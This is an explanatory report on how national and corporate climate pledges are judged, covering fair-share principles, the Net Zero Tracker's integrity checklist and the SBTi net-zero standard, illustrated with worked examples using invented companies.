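The Climate Vulnerable Forum had an interest in the outcome. Its secretariat advised on which parameters for the pilot version would be "broadly consistent with CVF views" (Climate Vulnerable Forum, 2022), and 49 of its 58 members got a green light in the 2023 results. That doesn't make the result wrong. Discounting past emissions helps the historical polluters, and a group of vulnerable countries would be unlikely to choose that if it only wanted to make its members look good. CVF-V20 also reports that starting in 1950 instead of 1990, or changing the measure of wealth, makes little difference to the main findings. But these are variations of one formula, and CVF-V20 acknowledges that it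 is one framework among many.

The verdict on the largest economies depends less on the method. Oxfam (2023) tested the pledges of G20 members with three methods and found that almost every member fell short under each one. It also found that the rich members had pledged a much smaller fraction of their fair share than the others.

### Germany under two principles

The choice of principle can completely change the answer for a single country. Ritz discusses a well-known carbon budget for Germany based on equal emissions per person. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a scientific body that advises the government, started with a global budget that gave a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C, and assigned Germany a share in proportion to its present population. That share was 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, which would last nine or ten years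 at Germany's 2019 rate of about 0.7 billion tonnes a year.

The council's calculation leaves out everything Germany emitted before 2020. One way to include historical responsibility is to give everyone an equal share of emissions since 1990. The world emitted about 880 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1990 and 2019, and Germany emitted about 26 billion of them. Germany has about 1.1 percent of the world's people, so its equal share would have been a little under 10 billion tonnes.

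| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Equal shares from 2020 | Equal shares since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's share of the remaining global budget | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Germany's equal share of emissions, 1990–2019 | not counted | +9.7 |
| What Germany emitted, 1990–2019 | not counted | −26.2 |
| What Germany may still emit | 6.7 | −9.8 |

Under the second principle, Germany used up its share long ago and owes the rest of the world almost 10 billion tonnes. It could make up for this only by removing carbon from the air or paying for cuts elsewhere. A more careful calculation would give a slightly smaller debt, because Germany had a larger share of the world's population in 1990. Discounting past emissions, as the Traffic Light Assessment does, also shrinks the debt, but even if only half of Germany's excess counted, its allowance would be about −1.6 billion tonnes. Taking ability to pay into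 account would reduce the allowance further.

In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court used a budget of 6.7 billion tonnes when it ordered parliament to set targets for the years after 2030. The targets in the government's draft law then added up to more than 8.2 billion tonnes. This exceeded the budget by over a fifth under the more lenient principle, and by about 18 billion tonnes under the stricter one.

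### Can a range of principles be neutral?

Ritz defends the Tracker's approach of combining many studies, starting with what courts have done without it. In the 2019 Urgenda case, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25 percent below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. Ritz traces the number to a table in a 2007 IPCC report, which drew on 16 studies of fair shares and gave a range of 25–40 percent for developed countries. The court took the least demanding end of that range. The figure was also badly out of date by 2019, because emissions had continued since the report. By the Tracker's numbers for the European Union, a 25 percent cut was by then close to the limit for 3 °C.

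The German court used more recent data but relied on one principle of fairness, while acknowledging others. Ritz argues that the Tracker's method avoids both weaknesses. It uses more than twice as many studies as the 2007 table, sorts them into categories that the IPCC recognises, and can incorporate new data as emissions change. Judges can often consider only the evidence that the parties bring, and may lack the time or authority to compare dozens of academic studies. A published range is a better basis for their decisions than a number chosen by one side.

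The defence is weaker because the Tracker's website did not fully explain how it turned the fair share range into a limit for each country, which a court would want to know. Ritz had to reconstruct the formula from the data.

Critics object more fundamentally that nobody can assemble a range of principles without making moral choices, because someone has to decide which studies count as studies of fairness. The IPCC listed one approach, equalising the marginal cost of cuts, only "for reference". The Tracker gives a cost-based group of studies the same weight as historical responsibility, so its range treats low cost as partly a matter of fairness.

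Even technical decisions have moral effects. When Ritz was writing, the Tracker discarded the lowest and highest tenth of results, but it now discards the lowest and highest twentieth. Because the countries' limits must still add up to the same global total, a change like this can shift effort from some countries to others, even though nobody has argued that the new division is fairer.

The critics are right about this, but their objection applies equally to the Traffic Light Assessment, the German budget and any other single formula. A range at least keeps one researcher's moral views from deciding the result, while a single principle is one that readers can see and reject. The best practice would be to publish a country's result under each principle separately. Readers could then be fairly confident about countries that fail under all of them, such as most of the G20, and would know that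 the result for a country like India depends on which principle of fairness they accept.

### How credible are the promises?

The methods described so far all grade what a government has promised, not how likely it is to keep the promise. *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022) reports a survey in which 829 experts in climate policy and science rated both how ambitious countries' pledges were, given what each country could afford, and how likely the countries were to keep them.

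The experts generally considered more ambitious pledges more credible, although the argument of Downs and colleagues about shallow treaties might lead us to expect the opposite. They rated the European Union highly on both ambition and credibility. Their credibility ratings were also closely related to the quality of a country's political institutions.

This doesn't refute Downs and colleagues, because the same institutions may produce both bold promises and the means to keep them. The survey also measures opinion, so an expert who admires a government may rate it highly on everything. It is mainly useful for rating credibility quickly and cheaply before anyone can observe the outcome.

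Rogelj and colleagues (2023), in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, relied on documents and projections instead of opinions. They examined 35 net zero targets, covering countries that each produce more than 0.1 percent of global emissions, and checked three things about each one:

1. whether the target was legally binding
2. whether the government had published a credible plan for meeting it
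3. whether current policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade

Researchers had high confidence in only about a tenth of the targets, including those of the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. The three checks don't require a carbon budget or a theory of fairness, so people who disagree about how much a country owes can still agree on how seriously to take its promise.

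Judging pledges by credibility alone can mislead, though. Rogelj, summarizing the 2026 UNEP report, points out that many countries need stronger policies to meet their NDCs, and that those on track typically set targets much weaker than their existing trends, so they will keep their pledges without doing anything new. The Tracker's analysts sensibly correct for this. When a target allows more emissions than they expect under current policies, they use the expected emissions in their projection, so a weak target doesn't inflate it.

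### What happens when we discount the promises?

Projected warming depends heavily on which promises researchers assume governments will keep. Rogelj and colleagues calculated median warming of 2.6 °C in 2100 if governments only continue with current policies, and 1.7 °C if they also meet every target, including net zero. Both figures use the same climate science, so the 0.9 °C difference comes entirely from the assumptions about governments.

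In the 2026 projections, most of the reduction in warming comes from the net zero targets, which fall due long after most of the politicians who announced them will have left office. Assuming that countries meet their NDCs lowers projected warming by only 0.2 °C in UNEP's figures and 0.1 °C in the Tracker's. Assuming they also meet all their net zero targets lowers it by a further 0.5 °C and 0.7 °C respectively.

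Researchers can leave out categories of pledges that fail some test. When the Tracker counts only binding long-term targets, its projected warming rises from 1.9 to 2.1 °C. UNEP's 2025 edition separated the targets that poorer countries set unconditionally from those that depend on foreign support. The Mail & Guardian reports that projected warming was 2.5 °C with only the unconditional targets and 2.3 °C with the conditional ones included.

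A more gradual method would give each promise partial weight. Warming is roughly proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide, so if we expected the net zero targets to deliver half the cuts they promise, we could estimate warming of about 2.25 °C, halfway between the Tracker's 2.6 °C and 1.9 °C. This is a rough estimate, because a country that misses its target may fall slightly short or abandon it completely.

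One large country can raise projected warming by completely abandoning its pledges. In 2025 the Tracker removed the US NDC and net zero target from its projections to account for the country's exit from the Paris Agreement, and this alone added 0.06–0.07 °C.

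## How does the Net Zero Tracker check the quality of a pledge?

Rogelj and colleagues judged national net zero targets with three questions. The Net Zero Tracker applies a longer checklist, its integrity criteria, to thousands of governments and companies. Its researchers don't calculate how much each government or company should cut its emissions, so a pledge can pass even if the cuts it promises are far too small.

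Four organisations run the Tracker: the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU) in Britain, the Data-Driven EnviroLab at the University of North Carolina, Oxford Net Zero, and NewClimate Institute, which also helps run the Climate Action Tracker. Philanthropic foundations provide all the funding, according to Net Zero Tracker's *About & Contact* (2024). The companies the Tracker grades pay nothing, whereas the Science Based Targets initiative charges companies to validate their targets.

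### From public documents to a database

Net Zero Tracker's latest annual report, *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), covers 4,062 governments and companies: 198 countries and territories, 722 states and regions, 1,185 cities and 1,957 listed companies. Almost half of them (1,926) have a net zero target or something similar.

The researchers select governments and companies mainly by size, whether or not they have made a pledge. They include every member of the UN climate convention, the regions of the 25 highest-emitting countries, cities of more than 500,000 people, and roughly the 2,000 largest listed companies. About 1,540 of these have no emissions target of any kind, and a rater that graded only existing pledges would miss them.

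Volunteers do most of the reading. Green (2026), in *Beyond the Snapshot*, puts their number at more than 700, from 92 countries. According to Net Zero Tracker's *Methodology* (2024), each volunteer attends a training session, then follows a codebook and searches websites, official documents, press releases and news articles for a list of phrases such as "net zero", "carbon neutral" or "climate positive". If one appears, the volunteer records the target's details, including its year, the gases it covers and any plans to use carbon credits. A second person then checks the entry. In an earlier version of the database, the two agreed in 94 percent of cases.

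The volunteers use only public information, partly to encourage openness, so a company with an excellent but secret plan gets the same result as a company with no plan. This seems fair for a rating of public promises, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a plan they have never seen.

The tracker's results depend on what its volunteers can find and read. The number of Chinese companies with net zero targets rose from 48 to 60 between 2024 and 2025, and numbers also rose in several other Asian countries. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this growth to better searches in languages other than English.

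### The criteria

The Tracker's researchers selected their criteria from three documents published in 2022. The first is the "Starting Line", which sets the minimum requirements for members of Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign for companies, cities, regions and other organisations. The second is *Integrity Matters*, the report of an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened to define a credible net zero pledge. The third is a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization.

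The UN was responding to doubts about existing pledges. *From drumbeating to marching* (Hsu, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that a lack of concrete results and evidence of misleading claims by large companies pushed governments and the UN to act against greenwashing. Several of the criteria address familiar ways to make a pledge look better than it is, such as leaving out most of the emissions.

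Straub and colleagues list eight criteria for companies, cities and regions. The table's last column shows what a pledge can leave unspecified and still pass.

| Criterion | What the pledge needs | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal status | Adoption, not just a proposal | How easily a later leader could drop it |
| Target year | Net zero by 2050 or earlier | How fast emissions fall before then |
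| Interim target | A target for cutting emissions on the way | The size of the cut |
| Published plan | An outline of how to meet both the interim and the final target | Whether the measures would be enough |
| Annual reporting | Yearly reports on actions and results | Whether the results are any good |
| Carbon credits | A clear statement on their use, including any conditions | How many credits the pledge relies on |
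| Gases | All greenhouse gases | How accurately anyone measures them |
| Value chain | All three "scopes" of emissions | How accurately anyone measures them |

The three scopes are standard categories in corporate emissions accounting. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own sites and vehicles, and Scope 2 covers those from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, including those from its suppliers and from customers' use of its products. For an oil company, Scope 3 includes the burning of the oil it sells, so a target that excludes Scope 3 omits most of the company's emissions.

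In 2021 the Net Zero Tracker also described "immediate emission-cutting measures" as a sign of a robust pledge, but the 2025 list has no separate test for them. The requirements for an interim target and a plan partly cover these measures, but the hardest ones can still be scheduled years away.

The checklist depends partly on the shared temperature goal. The 2050 deadline makes sense because the world must reach net zero carbon dioxide in the early 2050s to have a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The deadline also reflects a judgement about fairness, since the researchers apply it only within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But nobody has to divide a carbon budget to apply the criteria, and most of them would make sense for a pledge about something other than emissions.

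### Why do so few pledges pass?

A pledge must meet every criterion to pass. In 2025, 7 percent of companies with net zero targets passed (90 of 1,245), along with 6.5 percent of regions (14 of 216) and 4 percent of cities (13 of 337). In 2026, the figure for companies rose to 11 percent.

Companies do much better on most individual criteria. In the 2026 edition, 78 percent of those with net zero targets have a plan. According to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026), 93 percent of company targets cover Scopes 1 and 2, but only 48 percent fully cover Scope 3 and another 24 percent partly cover it. By 2021, 81 percent of companies had interim targets and 75 percent had some way of reporting progress.

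The pass rate is low partly because a company must meet every criterion. Suppose 70 of 100 companies meet each of seven criteria. If meeting one criterion didn't affect the chance of meeting another, the expected share meeting all seven would be 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8 percent. In practice, a company that publishes a plan is also more likely to publish progress reports, so more companies pass than this calculation suggests, though never more than the number that meet the hardest criterion.

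A single hard criterion can also produce a pass rate of 8 percent. Suppose all 100 companies meet six of the criteria but only eight meet the seventh. The other 92 fail, although each misses only one criterion.

| | Failures scattered at random | One hard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that pass | 8 | 8 |
| Companies that miss by one criterion | 25 | 92 |
| Average number of criteria met, out of seven | 4.9 | 6.1 |

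The actual results seem to combine the two patterns. Nearly a third of regional targets cover only carbon dioxide, and nearly 60 percent lack annual progress reports. Regions also rarely give clear conditions for using carbon credits, so few would pass even if they met every other criterion. Companies often fail on credits too. Almost a third of companies in the database allow themselves to use credits towards their net zero targets, and 60 percent of these set no conditions.

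The pass mark also exaggerates change. The share of companies passing rose from 7 to 11 percent, an increase of more than half, but if failures were random, a rise from about 69 to 73 percent on each of the seven criteria would be enough to produce it. Coding errors compound in the same way. If the 94 percent agreement between coders applies to single data points, and their disagreements are random, two coders would agree on all seven criteria for only about 65 percent of pledges. The check by a second person therefore matters a great deal, especially for cities, where only 13 pledges passed.

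Readers also cannot compare pass rates based on different lists of criteria. *Taking stock*, ECIU's 2021 forerunner of the Stocktake, reported that just over a quarter of companies with targets met the full set of criteria then in use. By 2024, fewer than 5 percent of pledges by companies, cities and regions met all the criteria, according to the University of Oxford. In the meantime, the researchers had adopted the 2022 standards and the number of companies with targets had nearly tripled, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that companies' pledges got worse.

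Even the current list is slightly unclear. The 2025 text lists eight criteria, but its charts show only seven, omitting the value chain, and the 2026 edition also counts seven. Whether the value chain counts matters because, if companies had to cover Scope 3 in full, fewer than half could pass.

An all-or-nothing rule suits a minimum standard because a detailed plan is worth little if the pledge leaves out most of the company's emissions, and an average would let the plan make up for the omission. But a pass rate alone is a poor measure of how pledges are improving. The Tracker's researchers help by charting each criterion separately. They could also report how many pledges fail only one criterion, so that companies and campaigners can see where a small change would achieve the most.

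### What can a passing pledge amount to?

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each emit 10 million tonnes a year. Alder promises net zero by 2050 across all gases and scopes, with a 5 percent cut by 2030. It has published a plan to cut its emissions to 7 million tonnes by 2050 and cover the rest with certified carbon credits, and it reports every year. Birch promises to cut its emissions 60 percent by 2030 and 95 percent by 2050, but does not say whether it will use credits for the last 5 percent.

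Alder meets every criterion as written, while Birch fails on carbon credits. Yet Alder has promised to cut its own emissions by only 30 percent in total, and Birch has promised to cut its own by 60 percent by 2030. The Tracker warns that many green lights on a company's profile do not necessarily mean its target is high quality.

The criteria also leave out some important details, such as whether a company has a separate target for carbon removals. More than a quarter of companies plan to use removals, for example by planting forests, but only 4 percent have such a target. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much a company will cut its emissions and how much it hopes to remove. Straub and colleagues note that Nestlé, Danone and Unilever all rely on land-based removals without specifying how much.

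Net Zero Tracker acknowledges a larger limit in *Global net zero commitments rise, even as U.S. federal government retreats* (2025): the Stocktake "assesses the strength of targets — not their implementation". A company could therefore pass in 2026, emit more every year afterwards and still pass, provided it reported the increases. The reporting criterion does at least give others the evidence to check compliance.

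Pledges need checking. Hsu and colleagues found little evidence that pledges by companies, cities and regions achieve their potential. In one study they cite, only a fraction of the European cities that had pledged to go beyond the EU's target were on track. The data are patchy, especially outside rich countries, so the finding partly reflects missing evidence and doesn't prove that the pledges failed.

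Companies can also weaken a pledge without dropping it. In the 2026 edition, 92 percent of governments and companies had the same or a similar target status as the year before. But among the 50 largest listed companies, which the researchers examined more closely, more had weakened or dropped their targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024. Some had relaxed their milestones, narrowed the emissions covered or begun to call a commitment an aspiration.

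A study of the 30 largest food and agriculture companies in the 2025 edition shows that a simple count of targets can miss a shift to later deadlines. The companies had 104 climate targets in January 2025 and 106 in July. Over those months they dropped ten targets due before 2030 and added none, while they added 15 targets for 2050 and dropped three.

Straub and colleagues point out that companies may have been dropping targets that were never credible. Green warns that some apparent backtracking in the data comes from a new definition or a corrected record. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they keep the old versions of each pledge.

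### Recalculating the promise

NewClimate Institute examines a smaller number of large companies in more depth in its annual Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor. Its analysts assess how a company measures and discloses its emissions, what targets it sets, how it is reducing its own emissions, and how it takes responsibility for the rest. They also calculate how large a cut the pledge actually commits the company to.

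Suppose a clothing company emits 20 million tonnes a year, 2 million in Scopes 1 and 2 and 18 million in Scope 3. Its "net zero" target covers Scopes 1 and 2 and a third of Scope 3, for a total of 8 million tonnes. It plans to use credits for 3 million of these. The company has therefore promised to cut 5 million tonnes, or 25 percent of its total emissions, although "net zero" suggests a cut close to 100 percent.

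The Monitor's first edition, in 2022, applied this approach to 25 large companies and found that their "net zero" claims amounted to cuts of only about 40 percent.

A figure like this is much more informative than a pass or a fail, because it would show that Birch had promised more than Alder. It also doesn't require a theory of fairness, since it measures only the size of a promise. An analyst still needs a benchmark to say that 40 percent is too little.

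The method depends on a company's emissions figures, which are less certain than they look. IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026) reports that accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by roughly a factor of two. If the clothing company's true total were 40 million tonnes and all the extra emissions fell outside its target, its promised cut would shrink from 25 to 12.5 percent of its total emissions. The analysts also have to interpret vague promises, such as those that rely on an unspecified amount of removals. This takes time and expertise, so it would be hard to do for thousands of companies. The two projects complement each other, and the Tracker's company profiles link to the Monitor's recent assessments.

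### Separating disclosure from alignment

Climate Action 100+, an investor initiative that presses large emitters to change, addresses the limits of a checklist differently. In 2023 and 2024, its benchmark assessed disclosure and alignment separately. The disclosure part covered what a company had published about its targets, plans and governance, while the alignment part compared the company's actions with the goals of the Paris Agreement.

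According to Climate Action 100+'s *Methodologies*, analysts assess the disclosure indicators by breaking each topic into smaller yes-or-no questions, which they answer mostly from company reports. This method resembles the Net Zero Tracker's checklist, but it is more detailed and has no single pass mark.

Other organisations assessed alignment. The Carbon Tracker Initiative compared oil and gas companies' possible spending on projects they had not yet approved with a range of climate scenarios. It compared electricity companies' planned closure dates for coal and gas plants with similar scenarios. RMI, a research organisation, did comparable work on carmakers, airlines, steel and cement.

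Suppose an oil company publishes its emissions, sets targets for every scope and links its managers' pay to them, but also plans several new fields that would make money only if the world missed its climate goals. It would do well on disclosure and badly on alignment. A single average would place it in the middle, beside a company that publishes very little but is closing its oldest fields. Investors would want a change of strategy from the first company and more disclosure from the second. Climate Action 100+ says its benchmark is "not a ranking tool".

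Most alignment assessments depend on climate scenarios, so they share some weaknesses with the Climate Action Tracker's modelled domestic pathways. To assess lobbying, the research group InfluenceMap examines whether a company and its industry associations support or oppose climate policies that fit the Paris goals. This does not require an emissions figure for each company. There is good reason to doubt a company's net zero promise if it pays an association to oppose laws that would help it reach net zero.

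Alignment assessments are harder to sustain for many companies. In 2024 InfluenceMap covered 165 companies, but the assessments of spending and production covered far fewer, including 34 electricity companies and nine steelmakers. In 2026 Climate Action 100+ assessed 161 companies on its streamlined benchmark but did not repeat the assessments for steel, cement, cars and electricity.

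## How does the Science Based Targets initiative validate a company's target?

A company like Alder, which promised to cut its emissions by only 5 percent by 2030, would meet the Net Zero Tracker's criteria. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) would reject that target because the cut is smaller than SBTi's minimum. According to Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard*, CDP (which runs a platform for environmental reporting), the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF founded SBTi in 2015. More than 11,000 companies now have validated targets.

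Companies currently submit their targets under Version 1.3.1 of SBTi's Corporate Net-Zero Standard. SBTi published Version 2.0 on 11 June 2026 and will start validating targets against it in early 2027. Companies can keep using Version 1.3.1 until 31 January 2028 (Watson, 2026, *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*).

### From commitment to renewal

Suppose Larch, an invented furniture maker with 3,000 employees, wants a target under Version 2.0 of the standard. SBTi (2026) requires Larch to register first, so that staff can confirm it is eligible and decide which rules apply. Larch may then announce that it intends to set a target. SBTi's public *Target dashboard* includes companies that have made such commitments as well as those with targets, so Larch could be listed before it has a target.

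SBTi does not validate targets from companies that extract fossil fuels, such as oil producers, because it has no finished method for such companies.

Next, Larch counts its emissions under the GHG Protocol, the accounting rules that define the three scopes. Its base year is normally the latest year with complete data. An outside auditor must give at least "limited assurance", meaning roughly that the auditor found no sign of serious error but checked less thoroughly than for financial accounts.

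Larch then calculates its targets with SBTi's formulas. It also writes a transition plan, which describes how it will meet them and which outside conditions it depends on. After its board approves both, Larch submits them to a validation body that SBTi recognises. SBTi's subsidiary, SBTi Services, carries out this validation.

The validators check the submission against each criterion that applies. They do not verify the emissions data, for which Larch and its auditor remain responsible. They confirm that the transition plan contains the required elements but do not judge whether it would work. This part of the process resembles the Net Zero Tracker's checklist.

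If the targets pass, the main details appear on the dashboard within six months, and Larch has 15 months to publish its transition plan. It must also report its progress every year, which companies can do through CDP under the current rules. If a merger or a corrected error changes its base-year emissions in any scope by 5 percent or more, Larch must recalculate them and revise any target that no longer meets the standard.

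Near-term targets run for five years. At the end, a validation body assesses Larch's progress. Larch can submit its next targets up to two years before the old ones expire, and must submit them no later than a year after they expire.

### The same percentage for everyone

SBTi has two classic ways of turning a global emissions pathway into a target for one company. The simpler is absolute contraction, in which every company cuts its emissions by the same percentage each year. For Scopes 1 and 2, each year's cut must be at least 4.2 percent of base-year emissions, so ten years of cuts at the minimum add up to 42 percent. That is close to the 43 percent cut in global emissions by 2030 that the IPCC recommends to limit warming to 1.5 °C, as cited in Trellis' *After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned* (2026).

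If Larch emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2025, all of it in Scope 1, it would have to cut 4,200 tonnes a year to reach 79,000 tonnes by 2030.

Until April 2026 the rule was much stricter for companies that started late, because they had to fit the whole 42 percent into the years left before 2030. That meant 8.4 percent a year from a 2025 base year and 10.5 percent from 2026, so Larch would have had to reach 58,000 tonnes. In an appendix to Version 1.3.1, SBTi (2026) concluded that such rates went far beyond what was technically feasible or needed for net zero by 2050. It now uses this formula instead:

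*yearly cut = total cut required by the net zero year ÷ number of years left*

A company must cut its Scope 1 emissions by 90 percent by 2050. Starting from 2025, that is 3.6 percent a year, which SBTi raises to the 4.2 percent minimum. Scope 2 emissions must fall by 100 percent by 2040, because the pathways assume that the world's power supply will be clean by then. That is 6.7 percent a year. A company with equal emissions in both scopes has to cut 5.1 percent a year.

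If Larch's emissions fall in a straight line, the new formula lets it emit 437,000 tonnes from 2026 to 2030, compared with 374,000 under the old rule. SBTi told Trellis that its level of ambition was unchanged, since companies must still reach net zero by 2050. But the extra emissions before then use up more of the carbon budget. SBTi set the faster pace for Scope 2 partly to keep cumulative emissions down, but that has no effect on a company like Larch that has only Scope 1 emissions.

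Pierre-Victor Morales-Aubry of the Carbon Trust, a consultancy, told Trellis that people call these targets 1.5 °C-aligned on the assumption that warming would stay within that limit if every company set and met one. He added that this assumption "might no longer be true".

The change also makes validated targets harder to compare. With the same 2025 emissions, Larch would have needed a 42 percent target in March 2026 but only a 21 percent target in May.

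### Convergence within an industry

The second method, the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach, is designed for industries such as steel and cement. It looks at intensity, meaning emissions per unit of output, and requires every company's intensity to converge on a single value for the whole sector by the net zero year. In its draft methods for Version 2.0, SBTi (2026) describes the calculation for a company's own emissions:

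*target intensity = (d × p × m) + S*

- *S* is the sector's intensity in the net zero year.
- *d* is the gap between the company's intensity in the base year and *S*.
- *p* is the fraction of the sector's total improvement that is still to come after the target year.
- *m* is the company's market share in the base year divided by its expected share in the target year. It cannot be more than 1, so a company that expects to lose market share doesn't get an easier target.

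Suppose the steel industry emits 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel in 2025, and its pathway falls to 1.4 in 2030 and 0.2 in 2050. The total improvement is 1.6, of which 1.2 comes after 2030, so *p* is 0.75. Company A uses a lot of coal, while company B mostly melts scrap. Each company's market share stays constant, so *m* is 1.

| Tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel | Company A | Company B |
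|---|---|---|
| Intensity in 2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Gap to the sector's 2050 value (*d*) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gap allowed in 2030 (*d* × *p*) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Target for 2030 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Required cut | 23% | 20% |

Suppose company B expects to increase its output from 10 to 15 million tonnes while the whole industry grows by 10 percent. Its market share will rise, so *m* falls to 0.73 and its target tightens from 0.8 to 0.64. But its total emissions only have to fall from 10 to 9.6 million tonnes, whereas absolute contraction at 4.2 percent a year would require a cut to 7.9 million. The more lenient result makes sense if B's steel replaces dirtier steel, but the industry stays within its carbon budget only if the other companies follow the method too.

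Version 2.0 keeps both methods. It renames the first one linear contraction and draws a straight line from the company's latest emissions to zero, or to whatever small amount the relevant pathway allows. In SBTi's illustration, a company emits 80 tonnes from making cement, which have to fall to 5 by 2050, and 20 tonnes from making machinery, which have to fall to zero by 2040. After five years it may emit 65 tonnes from cement and 13.3 from machinery, a total cut of 21.7 percent. (The draft gives 26.6 percent, because it subtracts 15 from 80 and gets 60.)

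### What Version 2.0 changes

The new standard divides companies into two categories. Category A includes any company with at least 1,000 employees or €450 million in turnover, along with medium-sized companies in high-income countries. All other companies are in Category B and do not have to set Scope 3 targets, publish a transition plan or have their base-year data audited.

Companies in both categories get more ways to set a target.

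| Emissions | Possible five-year targets | Required for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | A straight-line cut, a sectoral intensity target, or a schedule for replacing polluting equipment | All companies |
| Scope 2 | A straight-line cut or a rising share of low-carbon electricity | All companies |
| Scope 3 | A straight-line cut, a rising share of suppliers or customers that are themselves moving towards net zero, or separate targets for particular goods and activities | Category A |

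The equipment schedule is for companies whose emissions fall in steps, such as a cement maker that may not be able to cut its emissions much until it replaces a kiln. An SBTi representative told S&P Global that SBTi also restored an overall emissions target, which it had dropped while revising the standard, because companies found an overall target easier to use.

The *Main Changes Document* (2026) says SBTi removed two Scope 3 methods, both based on cutting emissions intensity by 7 percent a year, because no scientific pathway supported them.

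Scope 3 targets must now cover every category that makes up at least 5 percent of a company's Scope 3 emissions, with some exceptions. The GHG Protocol divides Scope 3 into 15 categories, such as business travel and purchased goods. A company with eight categories of 4 percent each could leave out almost a third of its Scope 3 emissions, although most companies' emissions are probably more concentrated.

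Under Version 2.0, a net zero target is optional. SBTi points out that companies could already set near-term targets alone, under separate criteria that Version 2.0 replaces. Most seem to have done so, since only a little over 2,600 net zero targets were validated under the previous standard, according to Net Zero Tracker. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that SBTi also dropped the requirement for targets to be consistent with 1.5 °C, though its stated mission still includes that limit.

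### Best efforts

Until now, SBTi has checked a target when a company set it and again every five years. Version 2.0 adds an assessment of whether the company has met its target. Category A companies must have their progress reports audited.

The draft methods compare emissions with the target only in the final year. Version 2.0's straight line to zero in 2050 would require Larch to cut its annual emissions from 100,000 to 80,000 tonnes by 2030. Larch would meet this target whether it cut steadily, emitting 440,000 tonnes over the five years, or changed nothing until the last year, emitting 480,000.

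Larch could also miss the target and remain in the programme. Companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis, meaning they must use every means available, disclose what held them back and explain what they are doing about it. SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, argues in the foreword that companies set targets in good faith and then find they depend on technologies that are not ready and on thousands of suppliers they do not control.

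SBTi warns that a company that falls behind will face steeper cuts in the next cycle, but under the draft formula this penalty is mild. If Larch emits 86,000 tonnes in 2030 instead of 80,000, it must cut 4,300 tonnes a year to follow a straight line to 2050, instead of 4,000. Either way, the annual cut is 5% of its 2030 emissions. SBTi also plans to set minimum progress criteria for companies that want to renew their targets. Without sufficiently strict criteria, a company could fall short every five years and keep getting new targets validated.

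Like the Paris Agreement's lack of penalties, this approach may well keep more participants involved, but it makes a validated target weaker evidence of what a company will do.

### Paying for ongoing emissions

Companies cannot use carbon credits to meet their targets under either version of the standard. But Version 2.0 offers three levels of optional recognition to companies that pay for climate action elsewhere while they are still emitting. The table shows what each level would require from a company that emits 1 million tonnes a year.

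| Level | Emissions covered | What the company pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 10,000 tonnes (1%) | An equal amount of cuts or removals, or a budget at a carbon price it chooses |
| Advanced | 100,000 tonnes (10%) | An equal amount of cuts or removals, or a budget of $2 million at $20 per tonne |
| Leadership | 1 million tonnes (100%) | A budget of $80 million at $80 per tonne |

At the top level, the company first has to pay for verified cuts or removals equal to its emissions. At $10 per tonne, these would cost $10 million, and the remaining $70 million would go to other climate work such as research or adaptation. At the lowest level, a company could qualify by buying only 10,000 cheap credits and then advertise SBTi's recognition.

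From 2035, Category A companies will have to support carbon removals equal to at least 1 percent of their ongoing emissions. Slaughter and May reports that this share rises to 100 percent by the net zero year.

### NewClimate Institute's assessment

In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, an assessment for NewClimate Institute, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) call the standard a mature framework that covers the key elements of a credible target. Transition plans are now compulsory, and companies must, where relevant, commit to phasing out revenue from unabated fossil fuels. Hans and Mooldijk also welcome the greater focus on near-term action.

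Hans and Mooldijk mainly criticize the number of options companies now have, which means that validation reveals little about a target's quality. This was already a problem under the old standard. SBTi validated targets from the ultra-fast fashion company Shein as consistent with 1.5 °C. That put Shein in the same category as H&M, although Hans and Mooldijk consider the two companies' climate strategies substantially different in integrity. They fear that SBTi will become a campaign to get more companies involved and will no longer identify the leaders.

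They also doubt some of the new options. They know of little evidence that targets for the share of suppliers or customers moving towards net zero reduce emissions, and SBTi gives only limited guidance on how to set them. In the draft methods, a supplier can count as "aligned", and the example given there requires a company to raise its aligned share from 15 to 70 percent in five years. If suppliers qualify mainly by setting their own targets, the company could meet its target before anyone's emissions fall.

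Another gap is that a company can buy certificates for solar power generated on summer afternoons and count them against the coal power it uses on winter nights. An earlier draft would have required large users to begin matching their electricity consumption with low-carbon power hour by hour. The final version only requires them to report how much they match, and offers optional recognition to those that match at least half. Hans and Mooldijk call this a missed opportunity because they believe hourly matching leads to more investment in renewable power.

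SBTi could fix some of these problems in its forthcoming standards for particular industries. For carmakers, NewClimate wants compulsory targets for the zero-emission share of the vehicles they sell. Such a target would be easy to compare between companies and would be a better guide to a carmaker's future than how many of its suppliers have made pledges.

### Do equal cuts reward high emitters?

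Critics object that equal percentage cuts favour companies that start with high emissions. If companies A and B from the steel example both cut their intensity by 21 percent, A ends at about 1.7 tonnes per tonne of steel and B at 0.8. A is still allowed to emit more than twice as much per tonne as B because it did so before. B may also find further cuts harder, since it has already made the easy ones.

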